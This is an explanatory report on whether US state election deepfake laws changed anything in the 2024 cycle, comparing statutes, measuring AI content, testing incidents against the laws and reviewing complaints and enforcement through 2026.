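# Did election deepfake laws change anything in the 2024 election cycle?

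## What the election deepfake laws required in 2024

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI or other digital tools so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Election deepfake laws restrict such material in election campaigns or require the people who distribute it to label it. On US election day, 5 November 2024, twenty of the fifty states had such a law. Several other countries, including South Korea and Brazil, had their own rules.

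Congress passed none of the bills its members introduced on AI in campaigns. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees the financing of federal campaigns, had declined to write a rule, and the Federal Communications Commission could not finish its rule for broadcasters in time, according to Public Citizen's *Twenty States Enact Laws to Regulate Political Deepfakes* (2024), a press release from an advocacy group that campaigns for such laws. Any effect of AI-specific law on the American campaign therefore had to come from the states.

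### How the laws arose

Texas was the first state to ban election deepfakes, with a law that took effect on 1 September 2019. A month later, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) addressed deceptive audio and video of candidates. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023. When a committee of the Montana Legislature requested examples in March 2024, the list for 2019 to 2023 contained only these five states.

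Fifteen more states passed election deepfake laws in 2024, after deepfakes had appeared in American elections. In July 2023, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited money on a campaign if it stays independent of the candidate) that backed Ron DeSantis used AI to imitate Donald Trump's voice in an ad attacking him (Axios, *Half of U.S. states seek to crack down on AI in elections*, 2024). In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) describes the robocalls as a catalyst for many legislatures.

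The bills were popular with both parties. R Street, a think tank, counted thirteen of the twenty states where they passed with more than 90% of the vote. Louisiana's Jeff Landry was the only governor to veto any that year, rejecting two over free speech. *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (Goldberg, 2025) examined ten of the laws and found that legislators worried about election security and their own reputations, but focused most on false information reaching voters.

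### How many were in force on election day

Published counts of state election deepfake laws range from 18 to 20, mostly because people counted on different days. Hooshidary and Kuckuk (2024) counted "at least 18" in September in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections*, a report for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Axios counted 19 on 22 September, and Delaware's governor signed the twentieth on 9 October. Larkin compared only 18 in January 2025, omitting Florida and Mississippi, which had both enacted laws in April 2024. Including Massachusetts can bring a count to 21, but its law dates from 20 November, two weeks after the vote, and expired the following February, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

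Twenty states appear to have had election deepfake laws in effect by the 2024 election. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, the fullest state-by-state list, gives the month each bill became law but not the day it took effect. The laws of Texas, Minnesota, Michigan, Indiana and Delaware had all taken effect before the election, but the total would be slightly lower if another state's law started later. The number of statutes is higher than the number of states because Arizona and New Hampshire each enacted two in 2024.

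California's best-known election deepfake laws mostly did not apply to the 2024 election. The governor signed three bills on 17 September 2024 (Governor of California, 2024). One of them, AB 2655, which placed duties on online platforms, took effect on 1 January 2025 (Skadden, *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content*, 2024). AB 2355, which requires political committees to label advertisements that use AI, took effect the same day (California Fair Political Practices Commission, *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act*, 2025).

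Only AB 2839, on deceptive election communications, took effect immediately. Fifteen days later, on 2 October, federal judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked enforcement of nearly all of the law, except a part about audio, while the case continued. California still counts among the twenty states with deepfake laws on election day, but mainly because of its older, milder law, which allowed deceptive media of a candidate if it carried a disclosure.

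The number of states with election deepfake laws had grown to 31 by July 2026, including some whose laws courts had blocked, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.

### Prohibition, disclosure and platform duties

R Street classified eighteen of the twenty states as having disclosure laws, which allow a deepfake if it carries a prescribed label. Idaho's law is formally a ban, but a label gives the defendant a complete defence, so its effect is much the same.

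The labels' wording differs by state. Indiana prescribes the words "Elements of this media have been digitally altered or artificially generated." Michigan's model label adds that the media "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". Goldberg objects that the labels disclose manipulation but not falsehood, which is a fair complaint about Indiana's wording but not Michigan's. Colorado requires the label to be at least as large as any other text on the screen, and both Colorado and Utah require hidden data in the file recording who made it, when, and with which program.

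A prohibition law bans covered deepfakes during a set period, even if they are labeled. Texas and Minnesota had such laws. The same deepfakes are lawful outside that period, so Hooshidary and Kuckuk call these laws "durational prohibitions" and find no state with a complete ban. MultiState classifies Oregon's law as a ban, but R Street classifies it as a disclosure law. California's AB 2839 came close to a prohibition because a label could make a deepfake lawful only if it was satire or a candidate's deepfake of themselves.

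A platform-duty law applies to the companies that host the material. California's *Elections Code section 20513*, part of AB 2655, requires large online platforms to have procedures to identify and remove certain deceptive content, such as a fake likely to harm a candidate's reputation, once someone reports it. Other deceptive content needs only a label. AB 2655 was the only American attempt at such a duty in the 2024 wave, and it was not yet in force when people voted.

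Legislators elsewhere mostly avoided conflict with Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. *An Act to Amend Title 15 of the Delaware Code* expressly exempts platforms for content that other people provide, and AB 2839 had a similar clause.

### What made a deepfake unlawful

A violation required a covered medium, a depicted person, enough realism, some guilty knowledge or intent, and usually a date close to an election. Legislatures defined each of these elements differently, which determined how much a law could have affected.

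The Texas offence is the oldest and the shortest. The Texas Legislature's *Election Code* makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The definition covers only video, so a robocall in a cloned voice appears to fall outside it. Someone who only reposts a stranger's deepfake does not commit the offence, because the offender must both create the video and cause its publication. Texas has no exemption for satire or news, so satirists rely on the definition of a deepfake, which requires an intent to deceive.

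The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* covers audio and images as well, and applies to anyone who "disseminates" them without the depicted person's consent. A "reasonable person" would have to believe that the depicted person really spoke or acted that way. Thirteen of the eighteen states in Larkin's comparison used some version of this test. It excludes cartoons and obvious jokes, however hostile, but not convincing parody, and Minnesota makes no exception for satire.

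The Minnesota rule also changed in the middle of the campaign. Until 1 July 2024, a person could be guilty if they "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake; from then on, prosecutors had to show knowledge or reckless disregard. The marked-up text in AGORA's *Minnesota H 4772 (Elections policy), Sec. 76-77* shows that the same amendment replaced the window of 90 days before any election with one that opens when absentee voting starts, or 90 days before a party's nominating convention. But the Minnesota Secretary of State's public leaflet, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), and several later summaries describe the older rule, so a Minnesotan who looked up the law could easily have thought it stricter than it was.

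Michigan's version is probably among the hardest to break. The *Michigan Election Law* covers only material produced by AI, so a misleading edit made by hand does not count. Distributors break the law only if they know the material misrepresents someone and intend it to harm a candidate and to change votes by deceiving people. Both results must also be reasonably likely. Even then, the material is lawful if it is labeled, though anyone who edited an existing recording must also point to the original. This section of the law has no exemption for satire, but the law firm Elias Law Group notes that a separate Michigan rule on AI in paid political advertisements does.

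Indiana took the opposite approach on nearly every point. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1133* (2024) is not limited to a set period before an election, and a campaign can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. But the duty to add a label falls on whoever paid for the campaign communication, so a meme that nobody paid for seems to need no label. The act's definition of "fabricated media" includes artificial people who resemble no one, but the label is required only for media depicting a candidate, so it is unclear what that part of the definition does.

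The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) was the broadest of the five. It covered fakes of candidates, elected officials, elections officials, voting machines, ballots and polling places. It required "malice", which meant that the distributor knew the content was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth. Satire was lawful only with the notice "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in letters as large as the largest other text. A newspaper could publish a covered deepfake if it clearly stated that the material was not authentic.

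These five states are not typical in their exemptions. Delaware's law is closer to the usual pattern, with a 90-day window and a short label. It exempts satire without conditions and news coverage that acknowledges doubts about the material's authenticity.

| | Texas | Minnesota | Michigan | Indiana | California (AB 2839) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2019 | 2023, amended July 2024 | February 2024 | March 2024 | 17 September 2024; court blocked most of it on 2 October |
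| Medium | Video | Video, audio, images | Video, audio, images, if AI-made | Video, audio, images | Digital audio or visual media |
| Subject | A real person | Any individual | Any individual | Candidates and officeholders | Candidates, officials, voting equipment |
| "Reasonable person" test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge, plus intent to harm a candidate and deceive voters | None for the label duty | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity |
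| Window before an election | 30 days | From start of absentee voting, or 90 days before a party convention | 90 days | None | 120 days; for elections officials and equipment, also 60 days after |
| Lawful with a label? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only satire and candidates' fakes of themselves |
| Satire exempt? | No | No | No | No | Only with a label |

Suppose that on 20 October 2024 a voter, acting alone and spending no money, posted a convincing AI audio recording in which a candidate for the state legislature seemed to admit taking a bribe. The voter knew it was fake and hoped it would swing the race. The post would have been a crime in Minnesota, and also in Michigan unless it carried a label. Indiana probably would not have required a label, because the voter had paid for nothing. Texas's law would not have applied, because it covered only video. California's AB 2839 would have banned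 the post three weeks earlier, but by 20 October the main rule was again the older law, which allowed the post with a disclosure.

Much of this detail is there for constitutional reasons. The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection, and a law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. To pass, the law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Short windows, intent requirements and exemptions all make a law narrower. California's legislators declared in AB 2839 itself that its provisions were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in free and fair elections, but Judge Mendez was not persuaded.

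Goldberg finds the window especially hard to defend. For the November 2024 election it ran from 8 July to 4 January, and with a special election and its primary soon afterwards, the law would have applied for nearly a whole year. Goldberg would prefer 60 days. But each narrowing that helps a law survive in court also means it covers fewer deepfakes, which reduces what it could have changed.

### What would count as a change

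An election deepfake law changed something if the people who make, distribute and host deepfakes behaved differently than they would have in the counterfactual, the same election without the law. Legislators mostly wanted voters to be better informed. Whether the laws achieved that is a separate question, and there is little reason to ask it if nobody's conduct changed.

One way the laws could have had an effect is by punishing violators. The evidence would be complaints, lawsuits and prosecutions under the new statutes. Even a conviction would be weak evidence that a new law mattered if prosecutors could have charged the same person under an older law on fraud or voter suppression. A lack of cases is also ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone obeyed the law or that nobody had heard of it.

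Labelling is easier to observe. If disclosure laws worked, the labels they prescribe should appear on campaign material more often in states with such laws than in states without them. Labels that advertisers would have added anyway, for instance to comply with a platform's own rules, are not an effect of the law.

A takedown that followed a court order or a demand under one of the statutes would be evidence that a law led to removal. An ordinary takedown by an American platform in 2024 is weak evidence that a law had any effect, because companies also remove content under their own policies and no law imposing duties on platforms was in force on election day.

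Deterrence leaves the least evidence because the deepfake is never made. Evidence of it would include advice from campaign lawyers, sworn statements from people who held back, or a fall in deepfakes when a pre-election window opened. A law can also deter lawful speech, as when a satirist withholds a joke for fear of a lawsuit. This chilling effect counts as a change too, although few legislators would have wanted it.

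Comparing states with and without these laws in 2024 gives a rough test of several of these channels. Of the seven states the presidential campaigns contested most, Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin had election deepfake laws, while Georgia, Nevada, North Carolina and Pennsylvania had none, according to Public Citizen's list. But online posts and campaigns cross state lines. A national campaign that labelled an advertisement to comply with Michigan's law might well have run the same version in Georgia. The law would then have changed conduct in both states, and comparing them would show no difference.

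## How much deceptive AI content circulated, and how much of it the laws covered

A law can only prevent or alter deepfakes that someone would otherwise have made. If people would have made few deceptive deepfakes in 2024 anyway, or if the statutes didn't cover most of them, even perfect compliance would have changed little. Several research teams tried to count the campaign's AI content, and their totals range from 71 items to more than 250,000 because they counted very different things.

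### The counts

The smallest totals come from lists of incidents. New York University's AI Political Archive ended up with 71 examples. *Launching the AI Political Archive*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, says the archive was meant to include harmless as well as malicious uses of AI, especially in state and local races. According to *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025), the team asked political consultants for material through their trade association and invited the public to send in more. The consultants sent very little, perhaps because voters dislike the technology, and research assistants found most of the examples. The 71 include a PAC's deepfake attack ad on X, but also a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model, which no deepfake law would cover.

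Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database is larger, with just under 500 entries, but it goes back to 2017 and includes posts by ordinary users. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that they started from English-language news reports of prominent cases and followed the links to others. They included crude edits made without AI, but at first left out audio-only material such as robocalls.

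Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined the 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. In one, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

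Studies that sample whole platforms report far larger numbers. For *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), Chen, Ye and colleagues collected about 2.5 million images from posts on X about the presidential election between July and September 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check each image, and it classified 12.33% of those it could process, or roughly 275,000, as AI-generated.

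The measured share of 12.3% is probably somewhat too high. On a test set of 1,200 AI images and 1,200 others, the model had an F1 score of 0.96 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). If that score meant the model missed 4% of AI images and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, the true share on X would be about 9%, since 0.96 × 9% plus 0.04 × 91% is roughly 12.3%. The error could be larger on real campaign material, because the non-AI test images came from a general web collection and not from political posts.

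The share was lower on Instagram, where *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an OpenAI detection tool to classify 5.2% of 239,526 election images posted between April and August as AI-made. The paper's automated labels, for topics as well as AI origin, matched hand-coding 85 to 92% of the time, which is low agreement for measuring something this rare.

Neither percentage measures deception. Some of the AI images on Instagram were too obviously fake for viewers to need legal protection from them, such as a mock "Back to the Future" poster featuring Trump and a picture of Harris dressed as Captain America, with a soldier behind her who had an arm growing out of his head.

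The best guide to the deceptive share is a smaller sample from the Purdue database. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential race by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Realistic attacks, the kind legislators had in mind, made up 11.6%, or about eight items. Realistic flattery made up another 10.1%. The remaining 78.3% were openly unrealistic, including several that used a dead internet-famous squirrel to support Trump.

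### Whether 2024 was an "AI election"

Many observers concluded after the vote that the feared wave of deepfakes had not come. Paul Barrett of New York University told the fact-checking site PolitiFact, "This was not 'the AI election'" (Tuquero 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). The article describes misinformation that relied mostly on older methods, such as false text posts and real footage taken out of context. It cites a report by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that others have overestimated AI's influence on election results.

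Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that every deceptive fake on WIRED's list could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. An actor can imitate a voice, and an editor can cut the word "not" out of a speech, as someone did to one by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. They cite the News Literacy Project, which found that such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election. They argue that the hard part is finding an audience willing to believe the message, and that AI does not help with this.

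Brennen and colleagues agree that the worst predictions did not come true, but they object to the claim that AI hardly mattered, because nobody has the data to support it. Google and Meta required some political advertisers to disclose digitally created content, and labelled those ads. But the label was missing from the ad libraries' metadata, the descriptive fields that researchers can download and search. A spreadsheet of Facebook's political ads had no yes-or-no column for AI, so the NYU assistants had to go through the ads on screen, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created".

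Other researchers had similar trouble with access. Yoshikawa and Roesner (2025) planned to use the programming interface to Meta's ad library for *Exploring Political Ads on News and Media Websites*. Meta rejected their application three times, although they had supplied a driving licence and a passport, and then required a notarised letter. They gave up and studied ads on news websites instead. Chang's team lost its source of Instagram posts in August, twelve weeks before the election, when Meta closed the research tool CrowdTangle.

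Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps, but note that other databases are of similar size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these lists draw on the same press coverage. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, reviewed about 15,000 new articles and other media items from the month to 7 October and found one new paid political advertisement with digitally altered content (*Part IV*, 2024). The NYU assistants, who examined the ads directly, found several county and state campaigns that had disclosed using digital creation tools.

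The sceptics are probably right about the presidential race. To affect the outcome, a deepfake would have had to reach millions of people, and reporters and rival campaigns were looking for one. The sceptics' case is much weaker for county commission and state legislative races, where a fake could reach a few thousand voters without any journalist noticing. Most of the candidates state election laws protect are running for offices like these.

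### Eight incidents tested against the laws

The table checks eight well-known incidents against the relevant state's law as it stood at the time, because counts of deepfakes do not show how many the laws covered. For two posts that circulated nationally, and so had no single relevant state, it uses the law of Michigan, one of the contested states.

| Incident in 2024 | Law tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
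| Biden robocall, January | New Hampshire | No election deepfake law yet |
| Apparent fake clips of Mark Walker, February | North Carolina | No law |
| Harris parody video, July | California | Posted before AB 2839; reposts covered for fifteen days |
| Trump's Taylor Swift images, August | Michigan | Inside the window, but coverage doubtful |
| AI parody of Mark Robinson, September | North Carolina | No law; the ad carried a label anyway |
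| Child after Hurricane Helene, October | Michigan | Outside the law: no real person shown |
| Braun advertisement, autumn | Indiana | Covered; label missing at first |
| Bucks County ballot video, October | Pennsylvania | No law; staged, and apparently made abroad |

The Walker clips come closest to what legislators feared. Walker, a former congressman, was running in a Republican primary for the House of Representatives when a PAC called the First Freedoms Foundation posted apparently fake audio and video of him on X. The two posts came down after a local newspaper asked about them, according to NC SPIN's *PAC meddling in NC-06 GOP primary posts apparent fake audio of candidate* (2024). Minnesota's law would probably have made this a crime, but North Carolina had no comparable law.

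North Carolina's other case was a television ad that would have satisfied most disclosure laws. A PAC paid for the ad, which used an AI version of Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor, to parody him. INDY Week's *AI Mark Robinson Is Coming to a Television Near You* reports that it opened with a notice that "A.I. TECHNOLOGY WAS USED". The state's disclosure rule was only a draft at the time.

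Whether California law covered the Harris video depended heavily on the date. On 26 July Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos for YouTube, posted a mock campaign ad in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris ridiculed her own candidacy. Kohls called it a parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was one. California's older law applied only in the last 60 days before an election and exempted satire. AB 2839 took effect 53 days after the video appeared. For the fifteen days until the injunction, anyone in California who knowingly reposted the video had to add the prescribed satire notice, a requirement Kohls sued over.

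Trump's post of 18 August is harder to classify. It combined pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts with a fabricated image of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him. He posted it within the 90 days before the election, when Michigan's law applied. But most of the women were AI-generated and did not exist, and two of the pictures were real photographs of a supporter. Michigan's law covers only AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether the Swift image came from AI or ordinary editing software. A prosecutor would also have had to show that Trump intended to harm a candidate. A false endorsement mainly helps the person who posts it, so the prosecutor would have had to argue that it hurt Harris.

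The last two cases fall outside the laws' scope. OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) reports that a picture of a crying child with a puppy in a boat drew millions of views and that many Republicans used it to criticise the government's disaster response. The picture was political, probably AI-made and misleading, but it showed no candidate and apparently no real person.

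The Bucks County video appeared to show an election worker destroying ballots. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* calls it a deepfake, but PolitiFact's reporting suggests it was a staged scene with fake ballots, of the kind that analysts attributed to a Russian network. Most of the statutes would not have covered the video even if it had been a convincing deepfake. Almost all of them protect candidates but don't address deception about the voting process, according to R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, which lists California as the exception. People who make such videos abroad also have little reason to fear a state court.

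One of the eight cases was clearly covered when it first appeared, and two more were covered briefly or arguably. Four of the other five occurred where no election deepfake law was in force. If Minnesota's rules had applied in every state all year, they would also have covered the robocall and the Walker clips, and arguably the Harris, Swift and Braun cases. The remaining three would still have been lawful. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the fraction covered means little. But they suggest that limits on where and when the laws applied excluded at least as much content as the laws' definitions did.

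The Purdue sample gives a broader estimate. Under the "reasonable person" test that most of the laws use, a law could cover at most about 22% of the sampled deepfakes, or about 12% if it also requires that the deepfake attack a candidate, as Michigan's does. Exemptions, time windows and state borders would reduce both figures further.

The length of a law's pre-election window could have greatly affected how many deepfakes it covered. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, assembled 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024, using the Purdue database, fact-checkers and news alerts. Of these, 149 date from 14 to 20 August, 77 to 83 days before the election. Michigan's 90-day window includes all 149, while Texas's 30-day window and any 60-day window include none. The cluster may partly reflect what fact-checkers were collecting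 that week, and many of the items were surely not realistic enough to be covered. Still, shortening a window from 90 days to 60 to satisfy a court would have excluded almost two thirds of this dataset.

### Why a quiet year does not show that the laws worked

Daniel Schiff, co-creator of the Purdue database, partly credited the laws for the low volume, telling PolitiFact that detection tools and public awareness, "as well as straight-up bans, I think all mattered". This is plausible, but the low volume does not support it, because the volume would probably have been fairly low without the laws.

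Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the same fears had circulated before the 2020 election and had not come true. Only Texas and California had election deepfake laws that year. Several other things also limited deepfakes in 2024. OpenAI and Meta reported that their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, Meta had its own disclosure rule for political ads, and campaigns were slow to adopt AI. Each of these would have reduced deepfakes in Pennsylvania, which had no law, as well as in Michigan, which did. R Street found no clear evidence that unlabelled deepfakes were less likely in states with restrictions than in states without.

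The small share of content that the laws could cover also doesn't show that they had no effect. If the laws deterred people, they would have deterred realistic attacks first, leaving few in the sample. If they halved the number of realistic attacks, the Purdue sample would have contained about sixteen without them instead of eight, and the share would have been about 21% instead of 12%. Nobody knows what the 2024 share would have been without the laws precisely enough to tell 12% from 21%, and a database built from news reports could miss eight items for many reasons.

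Later experience further weakens the inference that the laws kept deepfakes rare in 2024. By April 2026 more states had laws, yet political deepfakes had become common enough that The American Prospect ran an article titled *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The increase more likely came from better tools and more people using them than from the laws.

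## Complaints, lawsuits and prosecutions under the state laws

Prosecutors appear to have charged no one under a state election deepfake law over the 2024 elections. In 2026, candidates and their allies filed at least nine complaints in four of the twenty states that had such laws on election day 2024. By late November, none of the nine had led to a reported penalty.

### Who can bring a case, and what a violation costs

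According to the R Street Institute, thirteen of the twenty states use only civil penalties, two use only criminal ones, and five use both. The type of penalty largely determines who can act, because only the government can prosecute a crime, while the person shown in a deepfake can usually bring a civil case without waiting for an official.

That person would normally ask for an injunction, which in these cases is a court order to stop distributing the deepfake. Fourteen of the eighteen laws that Larkin compared allow injunctions, but their terms are very different. In New Hampshire, only the depicted candidate or election official can ask for one. Hawaii also allows requests from the attorney general, the campaign spending commission, county prosecutors, anyone else depicted, any candidate the deepfake is likely to injure, and organisations that represent the voters it might deceive.

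The other civil route is a complaint to the agency that oversees elections, which can investigate and then impose or seek a fine. Some laws combine lawsuits, agency complaints and prosecution. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) gives the example of a Montana bill under which a candidate could sue for an injunction and the state's commissioner of political practices could fine a first offender up to $500. Repeat offenders would go to a prosecutor and could face up to two years in prison after three violations.

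Penalties range from small fines to years in prison. In Michigan, a campaign that leaves the AI label off an advertisement risks a fine of up to $250 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for later ones, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. Larkin gives the maximum fine as $1,000 per violation in Utah and $10,000 in Oregon. Colorado instead sets a minimum penalty of $100 or, in some circumstances, a tenth of what the offender spent on promoting the deepfake. Alabama and New Mexico treat a first violation as a misdemeanour and a repeat as a felony. Minnesota allows up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for an ordinary violation, and up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for a repeat within five years.

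### The record for 2024

Larkin's review, published in January 2025, found "no apparent prosecutions" from the elections just past and called the laws "largely symbolic". The article compares the texts of statutes, leaves out Florida and Mississippi, and describes no search of court dockets or agency files. The lack of a search hardly matters for serious cases, because the trial of a campaign worker over a deepfake would have been national news. But an agency could have dismissed a minor complaint, or a candidate could have settled a small lawsuit, without any reporter hearing of it. For Texas, Minnesota, Washington, Arizona, New Mexico and Wisconsin, the conclusion that nothing happened is based on a lack of reports, not on the agencies' own records.

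Officials in three other states have since given firmer answers. Michigan's Department of State told Bridge Michigan in the summer of 2026 that it had received one complaint about undisclosed AI since the law took effect in 2024. That complaint seems to be about an advertisement in a 2026 congressional race, which would mean the department received none about the 2024 election. A spokesperson for Colorado's secretary of state said a complaint from August 2026 was the first to arrive within the legal time limits. The Source, a newspaper in Bend, reported that Oregon's secretary of state had received a few requests for investigations since the state's law passed in 2024, but that none had led to a penalty by the spring of 2026.

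People broke these laws in 2024. In Indiana, for example, the Braun advertisement first ran without the required label. New Hampshire prosecuted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocall, but under older laws. Opponents of Minnesota's law sued before any prosecutor had brought a case under it. Their suit was a pre-enforcement challenge, meaning that nobody had yet applied the law to them, as Eric Goldman's blog explains in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law* (2025).

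### The complaints of 2026

Only one of the 2026 complaints appears to have reached a ruling. In June the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank in Colorado, posted a 45-second video with an AI likeness of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator. It shows her as a supermarket cashier who keeps a customer's change to fund education. The video attacked Proposition NN, a tax measure on the November ballot that came from a bill Kipp had sponsored, but she was also running for re-election.

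Colorado law requires a label warning that the video "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The institute's label read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" It appeared in small type for about three seconds.

Kipp complained on 5 August, 90 days before the election and the first day of the law's general-election window, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*. The secretary of state's office opened an investigation two weeks later. In September it took up the case, writing that the institute had failed to include the required label.

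The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the label was deficient but dismissed the case because the law exempts satire and parody. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reports that the statute defines neither term, so Cowles had to decide whether the video qualified. The state had argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done. The institute replied that no reasonable person would think the scene was real. Kipp cannot refile the complaint. Two other deepfake complaints in Colorado were still awaiting review when the ruling became public on 25 November, three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN.

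Oregon has had at least four complaints. Its first investigation of the year concerned flattering pictures of Brooke West, a candidate for Deschutes County commissioner, on her own website. A consultant to one of her rivals complained that the images looked AI-made and carried no label. One showed West with two dogs in front of a mountain range, and another showed her on a building site. The state opened its investigation on 29 April, twenty days before the primary, and does not seem to have announced a result. The Source reports that the state declined to investigate another AI complaint from the same primary.

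The better-known Oregon case involves Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for the US House of Representatives in May. He had posted unlabeled AI videos of the Democratic incumbent, Janelle Bynum. One showed Bynum and the governor menacing children in an apparent Satanic ritual, and had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July.

Oregon's law covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe to be real, and this one shows the governor with glowing red eyes and Bynum with claws. VanderHart (2026), in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, finds it hard to imagine anyone being fooled, and Lockwood's reply to the state also cites the law's exemption for satire. The complaint dates from 15 May, and the investigation was still open later in the summer, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*. No outcome seems to have followed.

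A complaint filed on 19 October was closer to what the legislators had in mind, because the picture at issue, unlike Lockwood's demons, could easily have fooled a voter. "Don't Rank Julia", a political action committee opposing Julia Brim-Edwards' campaign for chair of Multnomah County, had posted a photograph in which she looked grim and, according to the complaint, 15 to 20 years too old. It resembled a frame from a 2023 television interview, with her expression changed and the trees behind her turned brown. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) describes the picture as another possible test of the law.

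Michigan's only complaint concerns an advertisement against Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for the US House. The ad seems to superimpose footage of her on a folder on President Trump's desk. The group behind it, Michigan Values PAC, denies using AI. An editor could have made the effect without AI, and Michigan's label rule applies only to ads that use it.

In Texas, Democratic lieutenant governor candidate Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September against the incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI-generated ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that the two sides disagreed about when the law's 30-day window opens. Goodwin argued for counting back from the start of early voting. If the window is counted back from election day, it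 opened on 4 October, after she had filed her complaint. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" but later removed the ads.

Other candidates sent cease-and-desist letters, which threaten a lawsuit but involve no agency or judge and can be ignored. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for the US House in Wisconsin, sent one on 30 September to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, over AI videos that attributed invented statements to her. In one, a fake Cooke promised to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Van Orden replied with an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and desist". These letters are poor evidence that the new statutes matter, because Jessica Bichler, a candidate in North Carolina, sent one in August over her opponent's AI ads even though her state has no law against them.

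### Why complaints stall

Suppose an unlabelled but convincing AI image of a candidate for county commissioner appeared on 5 October 2026, 29 days before the election, and a supporter complained four days later. The table shows when each later step would come if officials worked at the pace of real cases.

| Step | Pace in a real case | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Assumed | 9 October 2026 |
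| Agency opens an investigation | 12 days (West), 14 days (Kipp) | 21 to 23 October |
| Election day | | 3 November |
| Deadline for the investigation | 44 days after the complaint (Kipp) | 22 November |
| Hearing officer's ruling | Reported after 112 days (Kipp) | 29 January 2027 |
| Closing letter in a slow case | 341 days (Oregon) | 15 September 2027 |

The last row comes from a complaint under a different Oregon election law, which covers undue influence on voters. The Oregon Secretary of State (2026) received it on 7 May 2025 and sent a closing letter on 13 April 2026. Deepfake cases may move faster, though Lockwood's case was still open months after his primary.

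The Colorado dates suggest a problem with the law itself, because Kipp could hardly have filed earlier. At the same pace, a ruling by election day would have required a complaint by 14 July, three weeks before the general-election window opened. A fine after the vote can still punish someone and might deter the next campaign, but it cannot correct what voters have already seen.

An injunction could come much sooner, since judges can rule within days when they have to. But there appears to be no reported case of a candidate winning one under these laws. Candidates have good reasons not to try, since they would have to spend money on a lawsuit in the last weeks of a campaign, draw attention to the deepfake, and ask a judge to suppress political speech before anyone has fully argued whether it is lawful.

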